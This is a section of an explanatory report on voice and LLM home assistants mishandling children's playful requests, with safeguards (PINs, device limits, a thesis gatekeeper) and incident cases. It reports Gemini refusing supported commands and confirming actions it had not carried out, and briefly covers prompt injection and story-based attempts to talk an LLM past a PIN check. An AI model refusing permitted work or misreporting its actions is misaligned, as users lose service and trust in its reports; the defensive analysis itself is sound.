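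To recognize a child's voice, the agent needs a sample of it, which a company may keep for years. Andries and Robertson recall a 2015 attack on the toy maker VTech that exposed personal information about some five million parents and 200,000 children. Most of the children they surveyed (61%) were comfortable with a speaker that could recognize their voice, and the eight-year-olds were the most comfortable. That comfort is a weak argument for collecting recordings, because 71% would be upset if strangers could listen to what they said to the speaker, and few interviewees knew that outside companies might receive their data.

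For hazardous devices, a family can avoid much of this by storing only the voices of the people allowed to operate them. If the agent doesn't recognize an authorized voice, it leaves the lock and the oven alone, without having to determine whether it heard a child, a visitor or the television. This approach also relies on adult voices, which software recognizes best. The agent still has to process a child's speech to understand it, but it doesn't have to build a profile of the child or keep the recording.

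The arrangement would inconvenience guests, and a parent with a heavy cold might have to use the key. An older child with permission to unlock the door would still have to provide a voice sample or prove their identity another way. Since the published error rates don't measure how often a system mistakes a child for a parent, a recognized voice shouldn't be the only protection for a lock.

### Deciding which child may use which device

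By default, a smart speaker gives everyone in the room the same access. *Parenting with Alexa* (Beneteau, Boone and colleagues, 2020), a study that recorded families at home, concluded that a shared voice interface "democratizes family access to technology". A four-year-old who can't reach the light switch or read a menu can turn on the lights by asking. The study also found that the speaker disrupted access and sometimes caused conflict. Equal access is less welcome when it lets a young child turn on an oven.

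Parents may not think to restrict children's use of a smart speaker to operate appliances. In a 2022 survey of British parents by the regulator Ofcom, which Andries and Robertson summarize, the most common worry (37%) was that a speaker would misunderstand a child and respond with unsuitable content. The other concerns they list are about children asking for such content and the privacy of recordings. None involves a speaker operating an appliance.

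A restriction can apply to a person, a smart speaker or a device. Restrictions on a person match what parents usually mean ("Maya may use the lamp but not the oven"), but they depend on the agent recognizing Maya's voice. A restriction on the smart speaker in her bedroom doesn't need to identify her, but it doesn't apply when she uses the one in the kitchen. Parents can also block voice control of the oven for everyone, for example by not exposing it to the voice assistant in Home Assistant. Maya then can't turn it on by voice, but neither can the adults.

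A blanket ban on children's requests involving "the oven" or "smart-home control" would be too broad, because turning an oven off is usually safer than turning it on. Under such a ban, a child who saw smoke could not have the agent turn the oven off.

### When the strange words describe something real

An agent that has learned to play along with fantasy may dismiss a child who needs help, because young children may have no plainer way to describe a problem. "My toes have turned into icicles" could be the start of a story or a report that the bedroom heating has failed. "There's a troll at my window" could describe a shadow, a nightmare or a person.

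Toys have already responded poorly to children's feelings. Christ's College, Cambridge reports that when a child told the toy Gabbo he was sad, it answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot", and suggested carrying on with the fun. Emily Goodacre, who co-wrote the Cambridge study, warned that a child could be left without comfort from the toy or support from an adult.

Some children turn to a smart speaker when they are upset. A boy in Andries and Robertson's interviews said that on a really bad day he talked to Alexa because he didn't want to talk to a human. Others saw little point because they thought their parents would probably do something about the problem, while Alexa would only offer adverts. The agent can't rely on a child to fetch a parent after a failed request, because the preschoolers with the silent duck rarely asked for help.

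The agent can take such a remark seriously without deciding whether it is true. For the icicles, it can read the bedroom thermometer and, if the room is cold, raise the heating within limits the parents have set. For the troll, it can turn on a light, ask "Are you scared, or are we playing?" and offer to call a parent. If the child doesn't answer, or a door sensor has just detected movement, it should alert an adult anyway. None of these steps requires opening a door, and a mistake would only interrupt the evening.

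Alerting parents every time a child mentions a troll could also do harm. A third of the children in the Scottish survey said they would be upset if people at home could listen to everything they told the speaker, and most of those interviewed said they would use it less or tell it less if relatives or strangers had access. An agent that routinely passed on private conversations could teach children to keep quiet about what adults most need to hear. It would be better for the agent to alert parents only to signs of danger or serious distress, share no more than parents need to know, and tell the child, "I'm going to ask Dad to come and look at the window."

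### Whether a child's "yes" is consent

A four-year-old who shouts "Yes!" when the agent offers to unlock the front door may still be playing, or may want the real door open without understanding that a stranger could come in or a toddler could get out.

Children readily respond when a machine speaks to them. In Cheng and colleagues' recordings, the duck game prompted its players 91 times, and the children ignored only two prompts, even though the game had usually failed to respond to them before. One girl told her mother that it hadn't worked, then quacked again when prompted, and sighed. The children were prompted to quack, not to give permission, so the study can't show how often a child would agree to a dangerous action. But it suggests that a child's quick answer is poor evidence of careful thought.

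Studies of children already separate a child's agreement from a parent's permission. Before the toy sessions, Dangol and colleagues had to obtain both written consent from parents and *assent*, or the child's own agreement, from the children. A household agent can likewise treat a child's "yes" as a sign that the child wants to go ahead, while still requiring an adult's permission for anything hazardous.

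Parents can give that permission in advance. If they have told the agent that their eleven-year-old may unlock the door after school, her "yes" confirms that she wants to do something she is already allowed to do. The permission could be limited to certain hours, and it wouldn't allow her to use the oven or her little brother to unlock the door.

A child may also report somebody else's consent. "Daddy says yes" could be true, wishful or part of the game, and the agent can't tell which from the sentence. Even hearing an adult agree may not settle it. The parents in the duck study often joined in and quacked, and a father who hears his daughter defending the castle may call out "Yes, open the gates!" from the kitchen. He has agreed to the game, so the agent has to ask him specifically about the front door before unlocking it.

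A child's "no" needs much less scrutiny. If the agent proposes to start the robot vacuum and a child shouts "No, my Lego!", the agent can drop the plan at once without checking who is speaking or whether it's part of a game, because leaving the vacuum in its dock puts nobody at risk.

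## Confirmations, PINs and limits between the agent and the device

If an agent mistakes "Yes, open the gates!" for permission and orders the front door to unlock, other checks may still keep the door locked. The platform may ask for confirmation or require a PIN, or the family may have left the lock off the list of devices the agent can control. Most of these checks depend only on the command, so they work the same way whether or not the agent understood the request.

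### Google's three exchanges

Google Assistant, which Gemini for Home is replacing, passes each command to software written by the device's manufacturer. That software can carry out the command at once or reply with a challenge that the user has to pass first. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for manufacturers, describes two kinds of challenge: an acknowledgement, in which the user answers yes or no, and a PIN.

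| Step | "Turn on the lights" | "Dim the living room light" | "Unlock the door" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's first message | Device number and `on: true` | Device number and `brightness: 12` | Device number and `lock: false` |
| Manufacturer's reply | Success | Error: `ackNeeded` | Error: `pinNeeded` |
| Spoken question | None | "Are you sure?" | "Can I have your security code?" |
| Google's second message | None | The same command with `ack: true` | The same command with the code |
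| Manufacturer's second reply | None | Success | Success if the code is right, otherwise another error |

The first reply to a challenged command is formally an error, so the device doesn't change until a second message arrives with the user's answer. A locked door, for example, stays locked if nobody answers. The manufacturer's software checks the PIN. If it is wrong, the software can have the assistant ask again, and after too many wrong attempts it can send the user to the device's app.

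In Google's examples, the manufacturer never receives the user's words. "Open the castle gates" and "unlock the front door" would both arrive as `lock: false` and trigger the same demand for a code. Playful wording therefore can't bypass the check, though the check also can't detect that the user is playing.

Manufacturers may add a challenge to any device and may vary it with the circumstances. For example, a door could open without a challenge when the owner's electronic key fob is nearby. Google requires a PIN for these actions:

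- unlocking a lock
- opening or closing a door, garage door, gate or window
- disarming an alarm
- turning a camera on or off
- restarting, updating or reconfiguring a router.

Google advises against relying on a yes-or-no acknowledgement for security devices, but suggests it for locking a door or arming an alarm, actions that make a home more secure. Lights, blinds and ovens need no challenge.

Whether a PIN is required depends on how the manufacturer classifies the device. If a family operates an electric door release through an ordinary smart plug, the assistant handles it as an outlet, which doesn't require a PIN to switch on. A request to "open the castle gates" could then open the door without a PIN.

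### The air-conditioner rule in Japan

Google requires an acknowledgement for one everyday setting, the temperature of an air conditioner in Japan. Its guide doesn't give a reason or mention any safety rules, but Japanese rules on operating appliances remotely are a possible explanation.

In the guide's air-conditioner example, a user asks for heating mode without giving a temperature. The manufacturer's software reports that the unit would heat to 28 degrees, and the assistant includes that temperature when it asks the user to confirm. This kind of acknowledgement is useful because someone who had only remarked that the room was like the Arctic would learn what the agent was about to do and could object to the temperature. A bare "Are you sure?" about dimming a lamp gives the speaker nothing to check, and people can get used to saying yes without listening if they are asked such questions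 often.

The assistant also has to interpret the user's acknowledgement. The second message contains only `ack: true`, so the assistant has to decide what counts as a yes. If it accepts "Aye aye, captain!", the manufacturer can't tell from the message that the user answered playfully. An assistant should insist on a plain yes for a heater, even if it accepts loose or playful wording for a lamp.

### Locking and unlocking with Alexa

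Alexa sends a manufacturer different instructions to lock and unlock a door. According to Amazon's developer documentation, last modified in September 2026, unlocking is off by default. Even a developer testing a lock has to enable unlocking in the Alexa app first.

Amazon introduced unlocking by voice in May 2018, according to iClarified's *Schlage Smart Locks Gain Amazon Alexa Unlocking* (2018). Consumer Reports explained that the owner re-entered their Amazon email address and password in the app and chose a PIN, which anyone unlocking the door then had to say every time. Alexa disabled the feature after three failed attempts.

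Alexa's unlock instruction has no field for a code, so Alexa presumably checks the PIN before sending the instruction, and the lock's manufacturer has to trust that Amazon asked for it. With Google's method, the manufacturer checks the PIN itself.

Alexa does not require a code to lock a door, which is sensible because an unwanted lock usually does less harm than an unwanted unlock. A child pretending the house is under siege can still lock a sibling out in the rain. Google tells owners of the Nest × Yale lock to close the door before asking the assistant to lock it, because the lock only turns the deadbolt. If a child says "raise the drawbridge" while the door is open, the assistant could extend the bolt without securing the house.

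*Routines*, which run a stored set of actions when someone says a phrase or at a set time, might bypass the PIN. The lock maker Schlage tells customers that an Alexa routine can include unlocking. A playful parent could choose "open the castle gates" as the phrase that starts one. If Alexa ran it without asking for the PIN, a child could unlock the front door by saying the phrase during a game. Anyone who sets up such a routine should test whether it asks for the PIN.

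### What a PIN proves

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so a person guessing at random has a 0.03% chance of finding it in three tries. That is far better protection than a spoken yes. It is also well below the 6% threshold in the earlier calculation for a lock, where asking was worthwhile only if someone who didn't want the door open would pass the check less often than that.

A child who lives in the house doesn't have to guess the PIN, because the parents say it aloud at the door and the child may be standing next to them. Once the child knows it, a correct PIN doesn't show that the speaker means what they say or has permission.

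A PIN also fits easily into a castle game, because "Can I have your security code?" is what a sentry at the gates would ask. A six-year-old who knows the code will probably gladly give it. A child who doesn't may try "dragon", "abracadabra" and "please", and under the rules that Consumer Reports described, three failures would switch off voice unlocking for the whole family.

When the agent is unsure about a request, it therefore shouldn't send an unlock command and rely on the PIN to prevent a mistake. If the request is probably part of a game, the agent should leave the lock alone and not invite anyone to try a code.

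### Whether the PINs survived Gemini and Alexa+

With Gemini, Google appears to have stopped accepting spoken PINs. According to Google's help page, the Gemini phone app can't perform security-device actions that require a PIN. When someone asks it to unlock a door, the app opens or links to Google Home, where the user can operate the lock.

The evidence for speakers is less direct. The lock maker Nuki says customers currently can't lock or unlock a door by voice through Google Home, and blames the switch to Gemini and the way Gemini handles PINs. The same page still explains how to set a security code and lists the old commands, so a customer could follow the instructions and set a code that does nothing. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, on the Google Nest forum, ElPell described no longer being able to open a garage door from a watch while cycling home.

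Locking may still work with some products. Android Authority's coverage of the Gemini for Home launch included a request to turn on most of the lights "and lock the front door". Google hasn't announced the return of spoken PINs in its release notes up to June 2026, and its help page for the new assistant doesn't mention PINs or acknowledgements. Google doesn't let a home return to Google Assistant after the switch, even if the household misses these features.

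Refusing the "castle gates" request is safer than asking for a code, since it also stops a child who has learned the code. But it inconveniences people such as the cyclist, who now has to stop and take out a phone.

Alexa's rules have probably survived the move to Alexa+, but the evidence is incomplete. Amazon's documentation from September 2026 still lists unlocking as off by default, but it doesn't mention Alexa+ or PINs. eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R20* still tells customers to set a four-digit PIN, which Alexa requests when asked to unlock the door. A family that has moved to Alexa+ can check by asking it to unlock the door and seeing whether it requests the PIN.

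### Devices the agent can't reach

An agent can't misuse a device it has no access to. When Google first connected its Gemini phone app to home devices in 2024, it excluded some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, took this as a sign that Google had given some thought to prompt injection, an attack in which a model reads hidden text and obeys it as an instruction. The exclusion also protects against innocent misreadings, because it blocks those actions regardless of why the model attempts them.

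Google's current rules for the phone app are similar. The app can control lights, heating, blinds, televisions, washing machines, coffee makers and vacuums, and Google encourages people to phrase requests loosely. "The sun is too bright in the living room" closes the blinds, and "Help me clean up the kitchen" starts the vacuum. The app can act on hints, but mostly with devices that do little damage if it misinterprets a request.

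Google also warns that these controls are "for convenience only" and that people shouldn't rely on them if a device's failure to start or stop could hurt someone. So a family shouldn't rely on "turn the oven off!" as an emergency stop, though the agent should still try to obey it.

In Home Assistant, the owner decides which devices the voice assistant can reach. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* says this is meant to prevent people from operating locks and garage doors by accident. An LLM is limited to the same devices and can't perform administrative tasks. *Best practices with Assist* states that nothing is exposed until the owner chooses it, and recommends exposing as little as possible, mainly to save time and money.

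Some owners have reported otherwise on the project's forum. Linwood, in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, expected the system to expose neither of two door locks by default but found that it had exposed one. Another post, *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)*, describes a home with more than 300 items exposed by default. These are only two users' accounts, and the defaults may have changed since. But checking the list takes a few minutes, and an exposed lock is easy to overlook among 300 other items.

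Keeping a lock off the list of exposed devices may not be enough, because owners can also expose scripts. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that each exposed script becomes a tool that the model can call directly. A script can operate devices that aren't themselves exposed. If a father writes a script called "Let the dragon out" that unlocks the back door for the dog, the model can unlock the door without having direct access to the lock. The guide advises owners to describe each script well to help the model choose when to use it, but a child could still trigger this one by saying "let the dragon out" in a game.

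### Limits on temperature and time

A range limit rejects settings outside fixed bounds. A thermostat that accepts only 14°C to 35°C will reject a setting of 1,000 degrees if the agent takes a speaker's exaggeration literally. The limit does not block unwanted settings inside the range, such as 30°C after a sarcastic "Make it 30 in here".

A family can choose a narrower range. Limits of 16°C and 23°C would block the sarcastic request for 30°C and still let the agent respond to the Arctic remark. Limiting the size of each change would also help, since going from 19°C to 23°C because of a joke is more annoying than going to 20°C. Neither limit works for an oven, which has to reach 200°C to be useful, and that is too hot for a plastic tray left inside.

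Some devices have no range to restrict. A fan heater on a smart plug is either on or off, so the agent can't choose a lower setting. If the family has named the plug "Volcano", a child's request for a volcano could match the name exactly.

Time limits suit heating because overheating gets worse the longer the heating stays on. Locks can also have time limits, and Google added automatic locking to its Home app in June 2025. Relocking after a minute prevents the door from staying unlocked all night, but may be too late to keep a toddler in.

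### Starting an oven remotely

Google's limits on starting an oven depend on the method used. In January 2026, its automation editor became able to start appliances such as washing machines and coffee machines, but not ovens. In March, Google added a voice command to preheat ovens, so owners could start one by speaking but not through an automation.

A connected oven could also have its own check, such as a remote-start button that someone has to press on the oven before an app or assistant can turn it on. This would suit the volcano request better than a PIN, because the person pressing the button can see whether there is a tray inside. An agent that picks the oven by mistake would also usually be unable to turn it on.

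However, the button enables remote start for any request, not just the one the user had in mind. Suppose a mother puts a casserole in the oven at noon and enables remote start so she can begin cooking from work. If her son asks the agent for a volcano at three o'clock, the oven will accept the agent's command to start. An overdone casserole is a much smaller problem than melted plastic, but the child is in the kitchen with a hot oven.

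### Fixed rules for a model's commands

The most detailed test of such limits with an LLM is in a University of Sheffield doctoral thesis, *Speaking to the Edge* (Hewitt, 2026). Hewitt built a voice assistant that runs entirely on a computer in the home. One model turns speech into text and another, Qwen2.5, proposes device settings. A program called the gatekeeper then compares each proposed setting with a list written for that home.

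The list names every device, the attributes it has and the values that each attribute accepts:

```
"heating": {
   "options": ["on", "off"],
   "temperature": {"range": [14, 35], "step": 0.5}},
"front_door_lock": {
   "options": ["locked", "unlocked"]}
```

The gatekeeper rejects any device or attribute that isn't on the list, any option the device doesn't have and any number outside the range. It can reject part of a plan and approve the rest. It contains no language model, so the same command always gets the same result.

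Hewitt tested the system by playing 390 recorded commands through a laptop's speakers to a microphone unit 40 centimetres away. Volunteers had recorded some of them with a television, music or other household noise in the background. The home was simulated in software. With the larger of two versions of Qwen2.5, the gatekeeper intervened on 35 commands, about 9%.

| Reason for intervening | Commands | Example |
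| --- | --- | --- |
| The device doesn't have that option | 16 | Locking a window that can only open and close |
| The device doesn't have that attribute | 12 | Setting "pause" on a smart speaker |
| The number is out of range | 5 | Setting the air conditioner to 95 |
| The device doesn't exist | 2 | Opening a window in a guest room |

These interventions are useful even when the device would have ignored the command. Without them, the assistant's record of the home could list a window as locked when it has no lock, and the model would rely on that record for the next request.

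The assistant was still unreliable with the gatekeeper in place. 82% of the commands ended correctly, and about 70 did not. Some of those failures would have been missed actions, in which no device changed. The scoring may also overstate how well the rules worked. Hewitt filtered the expected answers through the same list before comparing them with the results, so if the list had wrongly forbidden a reasonable setting, the test would have counted the refusal as correct.

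In an earlier experiment without the gatekeeper, a speaker asked the system to "enable arming in the flat", and Qwen2.5 turned on the alarm clock. The gatekeeper's rules would presumably have approved this mistake, because the home had an alarm clock that could be turned on. The gatekeeper ensures only that each command is on the list, although Hewitt describes it as a guarantee that no unsafe command will reach a device. The sample list above includes unlocking the front door, so a mistaken reading of the castle gates would pass.

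### A library on the moon

Hewitt also gave three small models deliberately strange requests, again without the gatekeeper. All three refused "flood my house" and "set my house on fire". Those requests sound dangerous, so the refusals don't show how the models would handle a harmless-sounding request that could lead to a dangerous action. The test home apparently had no oven, so Hewitt couldn't test whether a request involving a volcano would lead a model to turn one on.

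Asked to simulate a library on the moon, Google's Gemma 3 turned the lights blue, closed the blinds and ran the air purifier. Qwen2.5 proposed settings for 24 devices. Its plan dimmed the lights, but it also listed the garage door lock as unlocked and turned off the washing machine, the dishwasher and the alarm clock, so the user could have overslept the next morning.

The third model, Cogito, responded to "prepare for the AI apocalypse" by locking the front door and listing the garage as unlocked, with the explanation that this would "allow escape routes". The garage may already have been unlocked, in which case nothing changed there, since Qwen2.5 gave the same setting when someone asked it to guard the home. But Cogito's explanation shows how a model can use a fictional scenario to justify leaving a door unlocked. If the garage had the same list of options as the front door, the gatekeeper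 would have allowed that setting.

These models are older and much smaller than today's best models, which might make more sensible plans. The rules would still be weak, because every setting in a bad plan can be valid on its own. A limit on how many devices one request may change would have caught Qwen2.5's plan for the moon. A rule that kept locks out of any plan for an atmosphere or a game would have caught the garage setting, but the software would first have to recognize such a plan.

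### When a check tries to be helpful

Strict rules also block reasonable requests. Someone who asks to lock a window probably wants it closed, but the gatekeeper rejects the command because "locked" isn't an option. Hewitt suggests that a future version could correct such commands by moving a number into the permitted range, matching a device name to the closest real one, or sending the error back to the model for another try.

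Each of these could turn a harmless failure into a wrong action when the request is whimsical. Suppose a child wants the living room "as hot as a volcano" and the model proposes 1,000 degrees. A strict gatekeeper rejects the number and leaves the heating at 19°C, but one that moves the number into range sets the heating to 35°C. If the model invents a device called `castle_gate`, strict rules block it, but approximate name matching could select `garage_gate`. If the model retries after a "no such device" error, it may choose the front-door lock, in which case the check has encouraged a substitution error.

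Changing an invalid value to the closest valid setting is reasonable for lamps, where the result is usually good enough. For heaters, ovens and locks, an impossible value is evidence that something went wrong earlier, so the safe response is to stop.

Hewitt's other proposals would add information that the list lacks. The rules could record who may operate each device, or forbid combinations such as disabling the security system at night. A parent could also approve risky actions on a smartwatch, which the system already uses as an alternative to the wake word. In the castle gates example, this would protect the front door better than a spoken PIN, because a child can't overhear a tap on a watch and the parent would see a request to unlock the front door, with no mention of castle gates or a dragon.

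### Keeping the checks out of the game

The table compares the checks on three requests when the agent has chosen the heating for the Arctic request, the oven for the volcano request and the front-door lock for the castle gates request.

| Check | "It's the Arctic in here" | "Turn the kitchen into a volcano" | "Open the castle gates" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledgement | Works well if it states the temperature | Works if it names the oven and an adult answers | Weak, because a child may say yes as part of the game |
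| PIN | Too much trouble for one degree | Stops a child who doesn't know the code | Stops a child who doesn't know the code |
| No access to the device | Nobody can adjust the heating by voice | The oven stays off | The door stays locked |
| Range limit | Prevents extreme heat only | Allows ordinary cooking temperatures | Has nothing to limit |
| Button on the device | Rarely practical | Stops the oven unless someone has enabled it | Would defeat the purpose of unlocking remotely |

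For a family with small children, the simplest choice is to remove the voice commands that unlock the door and start the oven. This works even if the agent can't identify the speaker or understand the joke. If the platform allows it, the family should keep the commands that lock the door and turn the oven off.

If an action still requires a check, such as a PIN, a story shouldn't weaken it. A child may say that the wizard has already given the password, or that the agent is now a guard who opens the gates for anyone wearing a crown. An LLM that is playing along might accept either claim, so it shouldn't decide whether someone has passed the check. Ordinary code can compare four digits with a stored number without being affected by the story. The agent can report the result in any voice, as long as it doesn't say the gates are open when the door is still locked.

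## What reported incidents show

Some families set a purchase PIN only after an unexpected order. Around Christmas 2016, Megan Neitzel of Dallas received a dollhouse worth about $170 and four pounds of sugar cookies that neither she nor her husband had ordered. Her six-year-old daughter, Brooke, had been talking to Alexa. According to CNN (2017), Neitzel then added a four-digit code for purchases. Other outlets retold the story many times, often with doubtful or wrong details.

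### What the child asked for

CNN reported Brooke's words from the family's Amazon app: "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" She then told Alexa, "I love you so much!" In this version, Alexa seems to have treated an invitation to play as an order. But in NBC DFW's *6-Year-Old Orders Dollhouse, Cookies on Amazon Echo*, Brooke recalled asking Alexa to please order her a dollhouse and some cookies, which is a plain request.

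The fact-checking site Snopes saw in a video of the log that Alexa had answered the "play dollhouse" question by apologizing for not finding an answer. When Snopes staff asked their own Alexa devices the same question, one reply was to shuffle songs by the band Bauhaus. Only the word "order" led toward a purchase, and Alexa then gave a price and waited for a spoken yes, handling each item separately. Amazon similarly told Adweek that Brooke would have had to order two items and confirm both by accident, so it thought the story was probably untrue.

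That argument works only if the confirmations were accidents. The goods did arrive, and a six-year-old who wants a dollhouse may well say yes twice and mean it. Most likely, Brooke asked plainly, Alexa understood her, and nothing checked whether she was allowed to spend her parents' money. This is an inference, because the log entry that Snopes examined ends in an apology, not a purchase. But it fits Brooke's own account, and it would mean that the missing safeguard was a check on her authority and that better recognition of pretend play wouldn't have helped.

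### Voices from television and radio

While covering the story, San Diego news presenter Jim Patton said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" Fox News' *TV news report prompts viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order unwanted dollhouses* (2017) described attempted orders from viewers' speakers. iTech Post's *Alexa Went On A Dollhouse Shopping Spree* (2017) stated that viewers had received dollhouses.

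There is little evidence for the second claim. Snopes couldn't find any viewer who had received a dollhouse, and a source told Adweek that orders didn't surge after the broadcast. Patton's words may well have activated some speakers, and Fortune (2017) repeated a local report that owners had complained. But those owners would still have had to confirm an order before Amazon shipped anything.

A British case is better documented. A television advertisement for Amazon's Echo Dot included the words "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food", and a viewer complained to the advertising regulator, the ASA, that their own Echo Dot had responded. Amazon marks its advertisements so that customers' devices will ignore them, but it confirmed that the viewer's device had started an order that day. The viewer cancelled it at once. Amazon said it would otherwise have cancelled the order automatically, since nobody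 had confirmed it. The regulator rejected the complaint.

Changing a thermostat doesn't usually involve a second step like that. In NPR's *Listen Up* (2016), the presenter reported that an earlier item about Alexa had set off listeners' speakers. One listener, Roy Hagar, wrote that his had reset the thermostat to 70°F (21°C). The evidence is one man's letter, but it describes an actual change to a thermostat when nobody in the house had asked for one. This happened because Alexa responded to a voice on the radio, and every later step may have worked as designed.

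The presenter then took the same risk again for fun. She addressed Alexa by name, listed commands such as preheating the oven, and told it to pledge "lots and lots of money" to the local radio station. Listeners could tell she was joking, but an activated speaker would have received only the words.

### Laughter that nobody asked for

In March 2018, Alexa users reported that their speakers were laughing at random. NPR (2018) published Amazon's explanation that Alexa could in rare cases mistakenly hear the phrase "Alexa, laugh". If so, the cause was a speech-recognition error and involved no figurative language.

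The explanation covers only some of the reports. Bloomberg News' *Amazon working to fix randomly laughing Alexa speakers* (2018) reported that some people heard the laugh after giving an unrelated command, which fits a misheard phrase, while others heard it when nobody had given a command. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon confirms Alexa is randomly laughing at Echo users* (2018) noted that Amazon hadn't addressed the unprompted laughs or explained why the mishearing happened. One Reddit user had tried three times to turn off lights that kept coming back on when Alexa laughed, and a misheard phrase could explain the laugh but not why the lights came back on.

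Amazon disabled the short phrase and replaced it with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which is less likely to be confused with other speech. It also made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing, so that anyone who still got an unwanted laugh would know why.

Neither change would transfer easily to an LLM agent that controls a lock. An explanation doesn't help much if the door is already unlocked, and removing one phrase still leaves dozens of others with the same meaning that the agent can respond to. A developer could still require one long, exact sentence for unlocking and have ordinary code check the transcript for it. That would give up some of the flexibility people want from an LLM, but only for the lock.

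### A dangerous answer to a playful request

In December 2021, a ten-year-old American girl asked Alexa for a "challenge to do". She and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, had been following a physical education teacher's challenges on YouTube, and she wanted another one. Alexa suggested touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug, a challenge it had found on the web, according to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*. This can cause an electric shock or a fire. Livdahl shouted "No, Alexa, no!" She was in the room, and her daughter never tried the challenge, according to NY1 (2021). Amazon said it had fixed the error as soon as it learned of it.

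Alexa correctly understood that the girl wanted a challenge, but it chose a dangerous one. It reportedly took the challenge from an article that warned readers about such stunts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon releases update after Alexa issues dangerous ‘challenge’ to child* (2021). If so, Alexa suggested a stunt that the article had described in order to discourage it.

No connected device changed in this case, so a PIN or a list of exposed devices would not have helped. The danger was that the child would carry out the action herself. Replying in words is usually the safest way to handle a playful request, but the reply also needs to be checked for suggestions that a child could dangerously act out. For example, an agent that joins in a castle game shouldn't suggest that the defenders light torches.

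### Ovens that came on at night

In 2019, The Spoon reported that June ovens, countertop models that owners could preheat from a phone, had turned on without their owners' knowledge. The Verge then described three cases.

| When | What the oven did | How the owner found out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A night in May, at 1:20 a.m. | Baked at 425°F (218°C) for more than four and a half hours | He had left potatoes inside, and they burned |
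| Another night, at about 2:30 a.m. | Broiled at 400°F (204°C) for hours | He woke up about four hours later, and a home camera had recorded the oven lighting up |
| A morning in late July | Preheated to 400°F | A notification on her phone woke her at 6:30 a.m. |

None of the owners reported a fire. June disputed the common description of the ovens as having turned themselves on. The company said in a statement quoted in Mic's *Some ovens randomly heated up in the night* that it didn't believe the cause was a software issue. Its chief executive, Matt Van Horn, compared the incidents to accidental phone calls and said that customers had probably tapped something in the app. One owner agreed that he might have done so while closing his apps before bed.

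June gave a different explanation for another of the ovens. Its support team blamed Alexa and said it had worked with Amazon to find out what happened. Digital Trends' *Your smart oven might be more ready for breakfast than you realize* attributes the blame to the Alexa integration instead. Neither report includes what Alexa heard, if anything. The cause could have been a misheard sentence, a television or a fault in the connection between the two companies' software. A voice assistant may have helped to turn on an oven by mistake, but nothing connects the incident to a joke or a metaphor.

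June promised a setting to disable remote preheating, although the feature would stay enabled by default. It also promised to use the oven's camera and door sensor to detect whether there was food inside, and to switch off the heat after a while if there wasn't. This second change would have limited the damage from an empty oven, but it probably wouldn't have helped the man with the potatoes, because his oven contained food.

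### Gemini for Home in 2026

The older cases involve assistants that mostly recognized set phrases. The fullest record here for an LLM assistant is that of Gemini for Home, because Google publishes its fixes every couple of weeks and technology sites report user complaints in between.

**Wrong devices.** "Turn off the kitchen" is a common figure of speech in which the room's name stands for something in it, usually the lights. In announcing a March 2026 fix, Google said that this command "now only affects lights", which implies that it had sometimes switched off other things too. Google also said that requests about a room no longer wrongly included devices without an assigned room. It didn't say which appliances had been affected or whether any food had spoiled.

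This is the closest reported match to the problem of the volcano in the kitchen. The assistant understood roughly what people meant but applied it to too many devices. Limiting the command to lights is a sensible fix. People who also want the coffee maker off will have to ask again, but the command won't turn off a freezer on a smart plug and spoil the food. The announced change covers only switching a room off, so it may not help with requests to turn the room into something else.

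**Commands refused.** In May, Google said it had reduced how often Gemini wrongly claimed to be unable to do things it supports, such as controlling lights, but the problem continued in other forms. *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) describes drivers whose commands had worked for months until Gemini began to refuse them. Gemini told one driver that it couldn't control smart-home devices "through Google Maps while driving". The cause was unknown when Horne wrote, and one user said the same commands still worked in the Gemini app. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a further update in November was meant to reduce refusals of complex commands.

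Not all of these failures can be blamed on LLMs. Voice commands for some lights were already failing under the older Google Assistant, and Android Authority quoted Google acknowledging the problem. People who complained about Gemini for Home often wanted Google Assistant back, but one specified that they didn't mean the past year's version.

**Actions reported but not carried out.** In September, dozens of people with smartwatches found that Gemini confirmed commands it hadn't carried out. The fault affected lights, air conditioners and vacuums, according to Android Authority's *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home* (2026), while phones and smart speakers worked normally. Google said within two weeks that it had fixed the problem. It later fixed rare cases in which sleep timers hadn't been set.

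A false confirmation is worse than a refusal because the user has no reason to try again. They can see if a lamp is still on, but someone who uses a watch to turn off the heating on the way to the airport may not discover for a week that it is still running.

Speakers also reacted when nobody had addressed them. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* that in October Google fixed a fault that made speakers say "sorry, I didn't understand" unprompted. The apology was harmless, but if the speakers were treating background noise as a request, a different noise could have been interpreted as a valid command. Google had already improved detection of "side-talk", meaning household conversation not meant for the assistant, in April and made Gemini better at ignoring background speech in June. Later release notes, which Droid Life reproduced, list a reduction in accidental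 activations.

Devices can also change without any speech. In August, some people's lights came on when they opened the Google Home app on an Apple device, and came on again seconds after they switched them off. Google fixed the fault the same day but hadn't explained it when Android Authority published *Google Home's rogue smart light problem should now be fixed* (2026). The software fault had nothing to do with language, but if the lights had come on just after a child asked for a volcano, the parents would probably have blamed the assistant for misunderstanding.

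**Mishearing.** A reviewer at Android Authority asked for Baileys, the liqueur, and found "babies" on the shopping list. The same reviewer's upstairs speakers sometimes answered requests made in the downstairs kitchen. Early users complained that Gemini cut them off while they were speaking, according to Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements*. Such an interruption could easily change the meaning of a playful request. For example, "Turn on the oven, said the witch" is a line from a story, but it would become a command if the assistant stopped listening after "oven".

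Google's November update also lets Gemini ask a follow-up question instead of guessing when several devices match a request. This should help when a request could refer to any of several lamps, but probably not when someone calls the door "the castle gates" in a home with only one lock, because only one device would match.

These reports don't show whether Gemini for Home is more or less reliable than Alexa+, because a company that publishes its fixes every couple of weeks will have a longer list of known faults than one that makes fixes without announcing them.

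### What incident reports leave out

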